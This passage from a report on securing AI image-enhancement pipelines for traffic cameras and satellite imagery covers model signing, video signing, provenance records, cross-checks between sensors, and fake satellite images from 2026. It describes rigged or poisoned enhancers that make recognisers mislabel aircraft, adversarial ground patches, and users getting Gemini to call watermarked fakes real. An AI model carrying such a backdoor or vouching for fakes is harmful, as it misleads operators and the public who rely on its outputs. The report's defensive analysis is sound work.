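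After training, the company packages the enhancer and signs it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presents a common format for this, developed through the Open Source Security Foundation. The format lists the hash of every file in the package, including the weights and configuration files, and covers the whole list with one signature. An attacker who edits only a small accompanying script would still invalidate the signature.

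The format did not yet record how the developer made the model. Maruseac and colleagues planned to add the sources of training data, the model version and the hardware, and Google (2025) hoped to extend signing to datasets. Developers can already list a model's components and ancestry in formats such as CycloneDX and SPDX. According to Sharif, who has drafted a proposed internet standard for this purpose, these lists provide no cryptographic verification.

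The company then publishes the enhancer, ideally in a repository that controls who can upload. In *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA reports that it has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. One of them is *TrafficCamNet*, a detector for developers of smart-city and transport systems. The catalogue lists seven versions but marks only the two newest as signed, so an operator running one of the other five has no signature to check.

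Both signed versions date from 2024, so NVIDIA seems to have signed them at least five months after making them. According to the catalogue, the signature verifies that the model has not changed "since its signing", so it would be valid even if someone had altered the files during those months.

When the city downloads a model, it recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. NVIDIA's instructions fetch the public certificate from its own catalogue server. An attacker who controlled that server could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, so the city would be safer obtaining the certificate once by another route and keeping a copy. NVIDIA also recommends checking the hash of the verification program, since a fake copy could accept any model.

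If the city retrains the enhancer on its own footage or compresses it for a small computer, the weights change and the company's signature no longer matches. The city then has to sign the new version itself and record which signed model it started from.

The city should also repeat the check every time the enhancer loads, or it will miss a file swapped after installation. An intruder with full control of the computer could also disable the check. The NSA guidance recommends secure enclaves, which are isolated areas for sensitive processing, and running the check in one would make it harder to disable.

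### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows who released a model and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the model was already rigged when its publisher signed it. If the Oak Ridge team had signed and released one of its rigged enhancers, every customer's signature check would have passed, and they would all have installed the same attack.

Signing reduces the number of people who can carry out such an attack. A stranger can still publish a rigged enhancer, but can't pass it off as the work of a known supplier if users check for that supplier's signature. The remaining attackers are the supplier, its staff, and intruders who alter the model before it is signed or steal the key. Some publishers sign through an online account instead of a stored key, which the OpenSSF format also allows, and anyone who takes over such an account can sign as its owner.

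After an attack is discovered, the operator can also use the signature to identify every computer that runs the bad version and the supplier to question.

The NSA guidance advises buyers to consider requiring model suppliers to certify formally that their systems are free from "known compromised data". An honest supplier could certify a model that someone else had secretly poisoned. NIST calls designing models that withstand supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem". It notes that ordinary security scans catch only some of the risks, and advises developers to treat models as untrusted components and limit the damage a malicious output can do.

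### An image from sensor to analyst

Images go through more hands than models do, and most of the steps change their pixels. The table shows where signatures can protect them.

| Stage | Traffic camera | Satellite | How protection can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the device | The camera processes and compresses the picture | The onboard computer stores the data | Someone alters the picture before the device signs it |
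| Leaving the device | The camera signs the compressed video | The satellite adds an authentication tag, if it can | The device has no such function, or an attacker has the key |
| Arrival | Video software checks the signature | The ground station checks the tag | The operator skips the check or accepts unsigned data |
| Preprocessing | Software decodes, sharpens or enlarges frames | Software corrects, resamples and enhances the scene | The earlier signature no longer matches the picture |
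| Delivery | The operator signs the result | The seller signs the package | The signature covers a picture that was already false |
| Recognition | The recogniser adds labels | The recogniser adds labels | Someone alters the labels afterwards |

On an authenticated satellite link, the satellite typically uses a secret key to compute a short tag from each block of data. The ground station recomputes the tag with the same key and rejects the block if the tags differ. The false fire data in the *Firefly* study would fail this check because the attacker doesn't have the key. But the tag protects the data only until they reach the station, and anyone with a leaked key could forge tags.

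For cameras, the industry body ONVIF has developed a common method of signing video. Compressed video stores a full picture only now and then, and describes the frames in between by how they differ from other frames. ONVIF's *Media Signing Specification* (2026) treats a full picture and the frames that follow it as one group. In the simplest case, the camera hashes the full picture to get *a*, and then computes for each later frame *F<sub>i</sub>*

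$$h_i=H\big(a,\,H(F_i)\big)$$

where *H* is the hash function. It hashes *a* and all the *h<sub>i</sub>* together, adds the previous group's *a* and some details about the video, and signs the result in secure hardware. Because each group contains a value from the one before, someone who removes a group or swaps two of them breaks the chain. Player software repeats the calculation and reports the video as authentic, authentic with missing parts, not authentic or not signed.

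The signatures sit in a part of the video file that ordinary players ignore, so an attacker can easily strip them out. The video then counts as unsigned rather than false, so a traffic authority has to reject unsigned video from any camera that should sign. The last seconds of an exported clip may also lack a signature. A recording of yesterday's empty junction still has valid signatures today, so the software should compare the video's timestamps with the current time.

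If pedestrians were removed from images on a roadside computer, signatures made in the camera would expose the change, but possibly too late to prevent an accident. The camera signs a group of frames only when the next group starts. At 30 frames per second, the first frame in a group of 30 waits one second, ten times the 0.1 seconds that Hasan and colleagues allow for a safety message. Cameras can sign parts of a group to shorten the wait.

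ONVIF's media signing specification covers compressed video from the moment the camera transmits it and excludes raw video. An intruder who controls the software inside a camera could therefore change the picture before the camera signs it. ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on*, a list of questions and answers, goes further than the specification and describes signing as proof that video is unaltered since it left the camera's sensor.

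In August, ONVIF (2026) released a near-final version of the add-on for testing, with the final one due at the end of the year. Some cameras can already sign video in other ways. Axis' *Signed Video* describes one such function, which owners of the Swedish manufacturer's cameras have to switch on. It is unclear how many traffic authorities use it.

Content credentials, a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, are signed notes attached to an image or video that record its origin and any edits. They suit processed pictures better than camera signatures do, because they can describe a change rather than only fail verification after one. In 2025, ONVIF and C2PA agreed to work together, according to Security Today's *ONVIF, C2PA Announce Collaboration to Strengthen Trust in Digital Video* (2025). The NSA guidance cautions that such notes alone can't show whether content is true.

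### Linking the original, the enhancer and the output

An enhancer legitimately changes every pixel, so its output never matches the hash of the original. The operator needs a record that links the two. If *y* is the original image, *M* the enhancer, *c* its settings and *M(y)* the output, the record is

$$R=\big(H(y),\ H(M),\ H(c),\ H(M(y))\big)$$

and the operator signs the hash of *R*. The settings include the enlargement factor and, for some generative enhancers, the starting value for their random choices.

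Each entry in the record helps detect a different kind of tampering. Suppose an intruder swaps the enhancer for one night. If the record contains only the original and the output, every frame from that night has a valid record, and nobody can later tell which frames went through the intruder's model. With *H(M)* in the record, the operator can find them all. Without *H(y)*, an attacker could replace the input frame undetected, and without *H(M(y))*, an attacker could do the same to the output after enhancement.

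A compromised computer could still run a rigged enhancer and record the hash of the approved one. An auditor can detect this by running the approved enhancer on the original image and comparing the result with the enhanced image on file. The comparison must allow for small differences, because processors can round numbers differently. This check works only if the operator keeps the originals, and it can't detect an enhancer that was already rigged when the operator approved it.

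Sharif states that no production system signs each output together with the model version and training data behind it. Satellite operators have introduced parts of such a record. ESA's *EO Data Provenance with KSI Blockchain* (2020) discussed certifying each processing step for images from Europe's Sentinel satellites. The Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem (2023), which distributes those images, describes a service that records each product's history and signs the entries so users can detect alterations. According to ESA, the entries can link a raw Sentinel product to the processed versions made from it. Sentinel images are too coarse to identify vehicles, but the same approach would work for sharper ones.

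The commercial satellite company Satellogic has digitally signed all its delivery packages since 8 September 2025. Its *Digital Signature of Aleph Deliverables* explains that customers can use the signature to confirm that nobody has tampered with the data since the company generated and released them. For an enhanced 15 cm image, such a signature would show that the seller had released the image, but not which enhancer had processed it or what the original looked like.

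### Generated scenes in Google Earth

On 30 July 2026, Google added an image generator to Google Earth, a service that many journalists and researchers use to check pictures from conflicts. Users could zoom in on a place, type what they wanted to see and get a picture based on Google's satellite, aerial and 3D data. Google withdrew the feature the next day after researchers showed how easily it produced convincing fakes.

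The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026) reports that journalists at the news agency AFP used the tool to make fake images of a nuclear site in Iran and a bomb crater in Russia. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), the analyst Matt Korda placed a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one.

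Google said that geospatial professionals had found the feature useful and that generated pictures did not appear to other users in the main view. Each picture carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that people could check with Google's Gemini app or its image search. The company acknowledged that some shared pictures appeared to break its rules and promised stronger safeguards before bringing the feature back.

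Critics thought the watermark gave too little protection. Korda objected that it left the checking to viewers, few of whom would bother before sharing a dramatic picture. Ross Burley of the Centre for Information Resilience, a London research group, warned that the feature could destroy decades of trust in satellite imagery overnight. The BBC found that the watermark worked on the generated images, but that users could get around the check and make Gemini describe fakes as real, according to PetaPixel's *Google Earth Pulls AI Image Generator After Users Created Misleading Images* (2026).

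The Decoder's *Google handed users the easiest possible tool for fake satellite imagery* notes that anyone can still alter a Google Earth screenshot with other software. Google's tool made this easier and put measured and generated images of the same places in one trusted service. Once a screenshot leaves that service, viewers can no longer see whether the image was measured or generated.

A watermark can expose some fakes, but a missing one doesn't show that a picture is real, because some image generators may not add watermarks and people can defeat the check. An analyst who needs to know whether a silo exists is better off with a signed original from the satellite's operator, because the signature can prove that the operator released the picture.

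## Independent verification of what the recogniser reports

A genuine, signed image can still be labelled wrongly, for instance if someone tampered with the enhancer before its supplier signed it. Independent verification means confirming a result by a method that doesn't use the component in doubt.

A fault in a component that two checks share can make both fail. Suppose two recognisers each mislabel 5% of vehicles. If their errors are independent, both mislabel the same vehicle in 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05). But if both receive images from one enhancer, and its output causes both to mislabel the same 2% of vehicles, they fail together at least eight times as often.

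Whether a check is independent therefore depends on which component the operator suspects:

| Second check | What it still shares with the main route | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass path | Camera, link, original file and usually the recogniser | A tampered enhancer |
| Second enhancer | The same | A tampered enhancer, even on images too poor for the bypass |
| Second recogniser, given the original image | Camera, link and original file | An attack fitted to one enhancer or recogniser |
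| Another sensor | The scene, and sometimes the computer or network | Objects added to or erased from the image |
| Another pass or provider | The place, but not the moment | A false or altered image file |
| A person who sees the original | Camera, link and original file | Wrong labels on objects that are still visible |

A person is separate from all the models but depends on the camera as much as the bypass does.

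### Running the recogniser without the enhancer

A bypass path also runs recognition on the original image, so the operator can compare the two labels. It needs no new equipment, but it doubles the recogniser's work. If the recogniser was trained on enhanced images, the operator may need a second copy trained on originals.

Suppose a tampered enhancer makes the recogniser mislabel 82 of 100 aircraft, and the bypass labels 80 of the 100 correctly. If the errors are independent, the bypass is right on 80% of the 82, so disagreement exposes about 66 wrong labels:

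$$100\times0.82\times0.80\approx 66$$

With an honest enhancer, the recogniser labels 96 aircraft correctly. The two labels still disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which causes about 22 false alarms:

$$100\times(0.96\times0.20+0.04\times0.80)\approx 22$$

The figures 82 and 96 match the results that Duba-Sullivan and colleagues got on ordinary photographs, but the 80 is an assumption. The calculation also ignores cases in which both labels are wrong but different, which would add a few alarms. The result doesn't depend much on independence, because the bypass is wrong on only 20 aircraft and so must be right on at least 62 of the 82.

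With the tampered enhancer, the labels differ for about 69 aircraft in 100, including a few that only the bypass gets wrong. A single disagreement is weak evidence of tampering, so an operator could compare 20 aircraft and suspect the enhancer if the labels differ for ten or more. This rule would wrongly flag the untampered enhancer 0.6% of the time and miss the tampered one 2% of the time.

Most of the false alarms come from the bypass, which misses 19 aircraft that are labelled correctly with the untampered enhancer. An operator who is mainly worried about hidden aircraft can count only cases where the bypass reports an aircraft and the enhanced route doesn't. This one-way rule still exposes 66 wrong labels but cuts the false alarms to about 3. It adds some false alarms when the bypass mistakes a truck for an aircraft, and it misses attacks that make the recogniser report aircraft that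 aren't there.

The bypass works on unenhanced images, so it is least accurate on the poor ones, where the operator most needs enhancement. The table shows the same calculation, per 100 aircraft, for bypasses of different accuracy.

| Bypass is right on | Wrong labels exposed | All alarms, tampered enhancer | All alarms, honest enhancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 78 | 79 | 9 |
| 80 | 66 | 69 | 22 |
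| 50 | 41 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 16 | 31 | 78 |

When the bypass is correct half the time, both enhancers cause the same number of alarms, so the total cannot reveal tampering. Below 50% accuracy, the untampered enhancer causes more alarms than the tampered one. The one-way rule still distinguishes them, but at 20% accuracy it detects only 16 of the 82 errors. On the distant number plates from Curitiba, an extreme case, a bypass could confirm almost none of the enhanced readings.

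Operators can partly avoid this problem by also enhancing clear images, such as close-up views, and comparing the recogniser's labels before and after enhancement. This would reveal a model-weight attack that acts on every picture of an aircraft. However, an attacker might be able to train the enhancer to mislead the recogniser only on poor images.

### A second enhancer or recogniser

A second enhancer can help with images that are too poor for the bypass. If it also leads to the right label for 96 aircraft in 100, and the errors are independent, comparing the labels from the two enhanced versions exposes 79 of the 82 wrong labels. If neither enhancer has been tampered with, the comparison would cause only about 8 false alarms per 100 aircraft.

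Those figures are optimistic because independent enhancers are hard to find. Two products adapted from the same public model may both have inherited compromised weights, and models of different designs can learn the same backdoor from one poisoned dataset. Even enhancers that nobody has tampered with may add the same false detail if they were trained on similar pictures. Buying from two suppliers is therefore not enough, and the operator has to ask each supplier which model it started from and which images it trained on.

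A second recogniser that uses the same enhancer's output exposes an attack only if the attack doesn't fool it too, which an operator can't count on. A recogniser of a different design that receives the original image is a better check because it bypasses the enhancer.

None of these checks helps if an intruder has erased objects, such as the pedestrians in the junction video, from the original frame. Hasan and colleagues therefore call for checks that compare the camera with other sensors.

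### Road loops, roadside radar and lidar

An induction loop is a coil of wire under the road that registers passing vehicles by their metal. It is a simple way to check a camera's vehicle count, but it can't detect pedestrians or read plates, and a lorry relabelled as a bus leaves the count unchanged. The loop's own error can also mask small differences between the two counts. If 500 vehicles pass in an hour and the loop's count can be off by 2%, ten lorries missing from the camera's count don't stand out.

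Roadside radar measures where objects are and how fast they move, so it could detect a pedestrian whom an intruder has erased from the video. But if the radar and the camera send their data to the same roadside computer, an intruder on that computer can erase the pedestrian from both.

Most recent research on comparing sensors concerns self-driving cars. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) describes an attack on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The attacker makes a pedestrian appear further from the car in the lidar data but keeps the false position in line with the camera picture, so a simple overlap check misses the attack. The proposed defence builds a graph of the objects and their relations from each sensor's data, then compares the two graphs to find the contradiction. The demonstrations use a driving simulator and recorded street scenes.

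Cameras with overlapping views can check each other. *AD²* (2026) uses images from three such cameras, taken at two successive moments, to train a classifier to detect perturbations that make the views or the moments inconsistent. A junction with several cameras could use the same idea, provided the cameras don't all depend on one computer or enhancer.

An attacker who can reach two sensors can make their outputs match. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) gave a car's camera and lidar matching evidence of an object that didn't exist. The attack simulated an infrared projector and false laser signals by altering the data, so it doesn't show how hard a physical attack would be. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), which checks radio messages between vehicles against their sensors, acknowledges the same weakness. It recommends either hardware that proves a sensor's output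 hasn't been tampered with or sensors that an attacker would have to compromise in different ways. For a junction, this suggests putting the radar on a separate network and perhaps having a different firm maintain it.

Sensor readings also differ for reasons other than tampering, such as dirt on a lens. *VALISENS* (2025), a system that combines sensors on vehicles and at the roadside, therefore also monitors the sensors' condition. There appear to be no published error rates for using loops or roadside radar to detect tampering with camera images, so an operator would have to measure those rates on site.

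### Radar satellites

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images from radio echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. It provides a largely separate view of a site, so an attacker who has altered an optical image would also have to alter the radar image to match.

*SAR-TopoGuard* (2026) uses radar images to find invented structures. It measures how abruptly brightness changes at each pixel, which gives an edge strength *g* for each image. It then calculates the share of the optical image's edges that lie where the radar image is flat. Leaving out small technical terms, the formula is

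$$\text{HFI}=\frac{\sum M\,g_{\text{optical}}}{\sum g_{\text{optical}}},\qquad M=e^{-10\,\min(g_{\text{radar}},\,0.3)}$$

The weight *M* is 1 where the radar shows no edge and about 0.05 where it shows a strong one. Suppose a picture has ten equally strong edges. If the radar shows a strong edge at all ten, the index is 0.05. If it shows no edge at two of them, the index rises to 0.24.

The method is meant for optical pictures that a model has generated from radar images, so using it to check an enhancer would be a new application. It might reveal a ship or building that the enhancer added, but it would probably miss an attack that makes a recogniser label an aircraft as a truck, because the real aircraft is still there and produces edges in both images.

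Recognising the same object in optical and radar images is also difficult. *MOS* (2025) presents a method for matching ships between the two. It reports that a substantial difference remains even after noise is removed from the radar images, because the two sensors work so differently. A radar image may therefore confirm that something is at a site, but not what it is.

### Several looks at the same place

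Satellites return to the same places, so an operator can compare labels from different dates. In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) tested whether one fixed pattern on the ground could repeatedly fool a classifier that labels the function of a site, such as "helipad" or "hospital". They used 66 sequences of satellite images, each with at least eight views of the same place.

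The team digitally inserted a flat, square patch into the centre of every view. The attacker knew the classifier completely and designed the patch using either the first image or the first four. Each cell shows how often the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label, then how often it gave any wrong label.

| Side of the patch | Designed on one image | Designed on four images |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 11.9%, 38.1% | 31.3%, 51.7% |
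| 40 m | 15.5%, 43.2% | 44.5%, 61.5% |
| 50 m | 19.2%, 50.8% | 53.1%, 67.3% |

Repeated views make the attack harder, but an attacker who has several earlier images can largely make up for this. Even the best patch often failed. If the views were independent, it would produce the chosen label in all eight only 0.6% of the time, so an operator would usually see the label change between dates. In one sequence, the classifier labelled a helipad as an office building in the first view but identified it correctly in the second.

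The study doesn't show how well such a check would work in practice. The classifier labelled each image separately, and the team chose only views that it had labelled correctly before the attack, so we can't tell from the results how often labels change without an attack. The team also chose views with little cloud, a high sun and a mild viewing angle, which probably helped the attacker.

If a rigged enhancer processes the images from two satellite passes, the second pass is a poor check on the first, because the enhancer will mislead the recogniser about the same class both times. The second image has to be processed by a different enhancer or left unenhanced. Vehicles also move between passes, so a missing aircraft may have taken off.

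### Fake images of the Iran war and Niamey airport

Earlier and separately acquired images exposed two fakes in 2026. Both were aimed at the public, and neither involved an attack on a recogniser or its preprocessing, but they show that an outside image can help establish that a picture is fake when the picture alone isn't enough.

During the US-Israeli war against Iran, the state-aligned newspaper Tehran Times posted "before" and "after" pictures that supposedly showed the destruction of American radar equipment in Qatar. The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* reports that researchers found the image was a 2025 Google Earth picture of a US base in Bahrain, altered with AI. A row of cars was in the same positions in the genuine and altered pictures. In Niger, pictures online appeared to show the main civilian terminal at Niamey airport on fire after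 a militant attack. Vantor's satellite images helped confirm that they were fake.

The same method can show that images from a suspect source are genuine. Iran released satellite images of more than 100 strikes on facilities of the United States and its partners. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes how Washington Post reporters overlaid them with the latest available images from the American company Planet Labs and with coarser European ones. The comparison suggested that the Iranian images were genuine. The reporters also searched older Planet images and found ten damaged or destroyed structures that the Iranian release had left out.

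Copies of a picture from one supplier count as one source. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that Der Spiegel removed images from its Iran coverage that were very likely AI-generated. They came from an agency called SalamPix and reached German picture databases through a French agency. Die Zeit, Süddeutsche Zeitung, Stern and other outlets were affected too. A reader who saw such a picture in three newspapers might have wrongly taken it as confirmed, even though all three depended on the same supplier.

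### Delayed and withheld satellite images

Independent images became scarcer as fakes multiplied. The New York Times counted more than 110 fake videos and images in the first two weeks of the war. Planet, whose satellites photograph most of the Earth's land every day, began delaying new images of the Gulf region by four days on 6 March. It soon extended the delay to 14 days and applied it to all of Iran. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that Planet said on 4 April it would withhold images of the region indefinitely, as the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do.

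Vantor also tightened its controls, though it said no government had ordered this. According to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026), the company can limit who requests new images and who buys old ones. Limiting sales of old images matters because analysts need those images for before-and-after comparisons.

The companies wanted to stop Iran from using their images to target American and allied forces. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from US companies, and Iran has other sources. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, said a two-week delay would be enough to prevent targeting. Even that delay is too long for many checks. The investigator Benjamin Strick says the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike are the most important for verification.

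SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet had restored Middle East imagery. But on 30 November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) still reported restrictions, which also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon.

The European Union also delayed some of its free satellite images, which were the obvious substitute. According to Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* (2026), it imposed a 24-hour delay in July on Sentinel-1 radar and Sentinel-2 optical images of part of the Sea of Oman, following an American request. Sentinel-1 images had previously appeared within three hours on average. The investigative group Bellingcat later found similar delays over Gaza, Israel and part of the West Bank, going back to March. The European Commission confirmed in November that restrictions existed, but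 not where they applied, according to Libnanews' *Satellitenbilder* (2026).

Sentinel images can replace commercial ones for some purposes. Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) reports that The Economist used Sentinel-1 radar data to verify destruction in Ukraine. But Sentinel images are too coarse to show whether a recogniser has mistaken a missile launcher for a truck. Airbus sells sharper images for a few hundred dollars each, which is affordable for checking one disputed site but not for checking every label.

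Independent images can also be unavailable without any public restriction. In MERIP's *Mapping Destruction* (2026), the researcher Jamon Van Den Hoek describes "embargoes", in which an unknown buyer acquires exclusive rights to all images of an area. His group also often lacks a usable image from before a conflict. These gaps are less of a problem for an intelligence agency with its own satellites than for a small state or a newsroom, but any operator who relies on outside images should save images of some of its important sites in advance.

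### People who see the original image

A person can recognise an aircraft even when a perturbation makes software mislabel it. Human checking can work even on the enhanced picture, because a subtle model-weight attack changes the recogniser's label but leaves the aircraft recognisable to people. It doesn't work for invented detail, such as a sharp but wrong character on a number plate, because that misleads people too.

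The analyst therefore needs the original beside the enhanced picture. Reference labels should also come from originals, unlike those in Vantor's solar-panel test.

Human review is slow, so a check that raises many alarms is a problem. Suppose a system labels 10,000 vehicles a day, and the labels from its bypass and its enhanced route differ for 22% of them. At 30 seconds per alarm, the review takes more than 18 hours. If the one-way rule cuts alarms to 3% of vehicles, the review takes about two and a half hours.

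Analysts should also check some objects on which the two routes agree, since both may be wrong. If one in 50 objects labelled "truck" is really an aircraft, an analyst has to check 149 randomly chosen "trucks" for a 95% chance of finding at least one aircraft.

Some original images are so poor that a person cannot identify the object either. If no other sensor or image shows what it is, the operator should record it as unidentified and keep the label from the enhanced image only as a lead.
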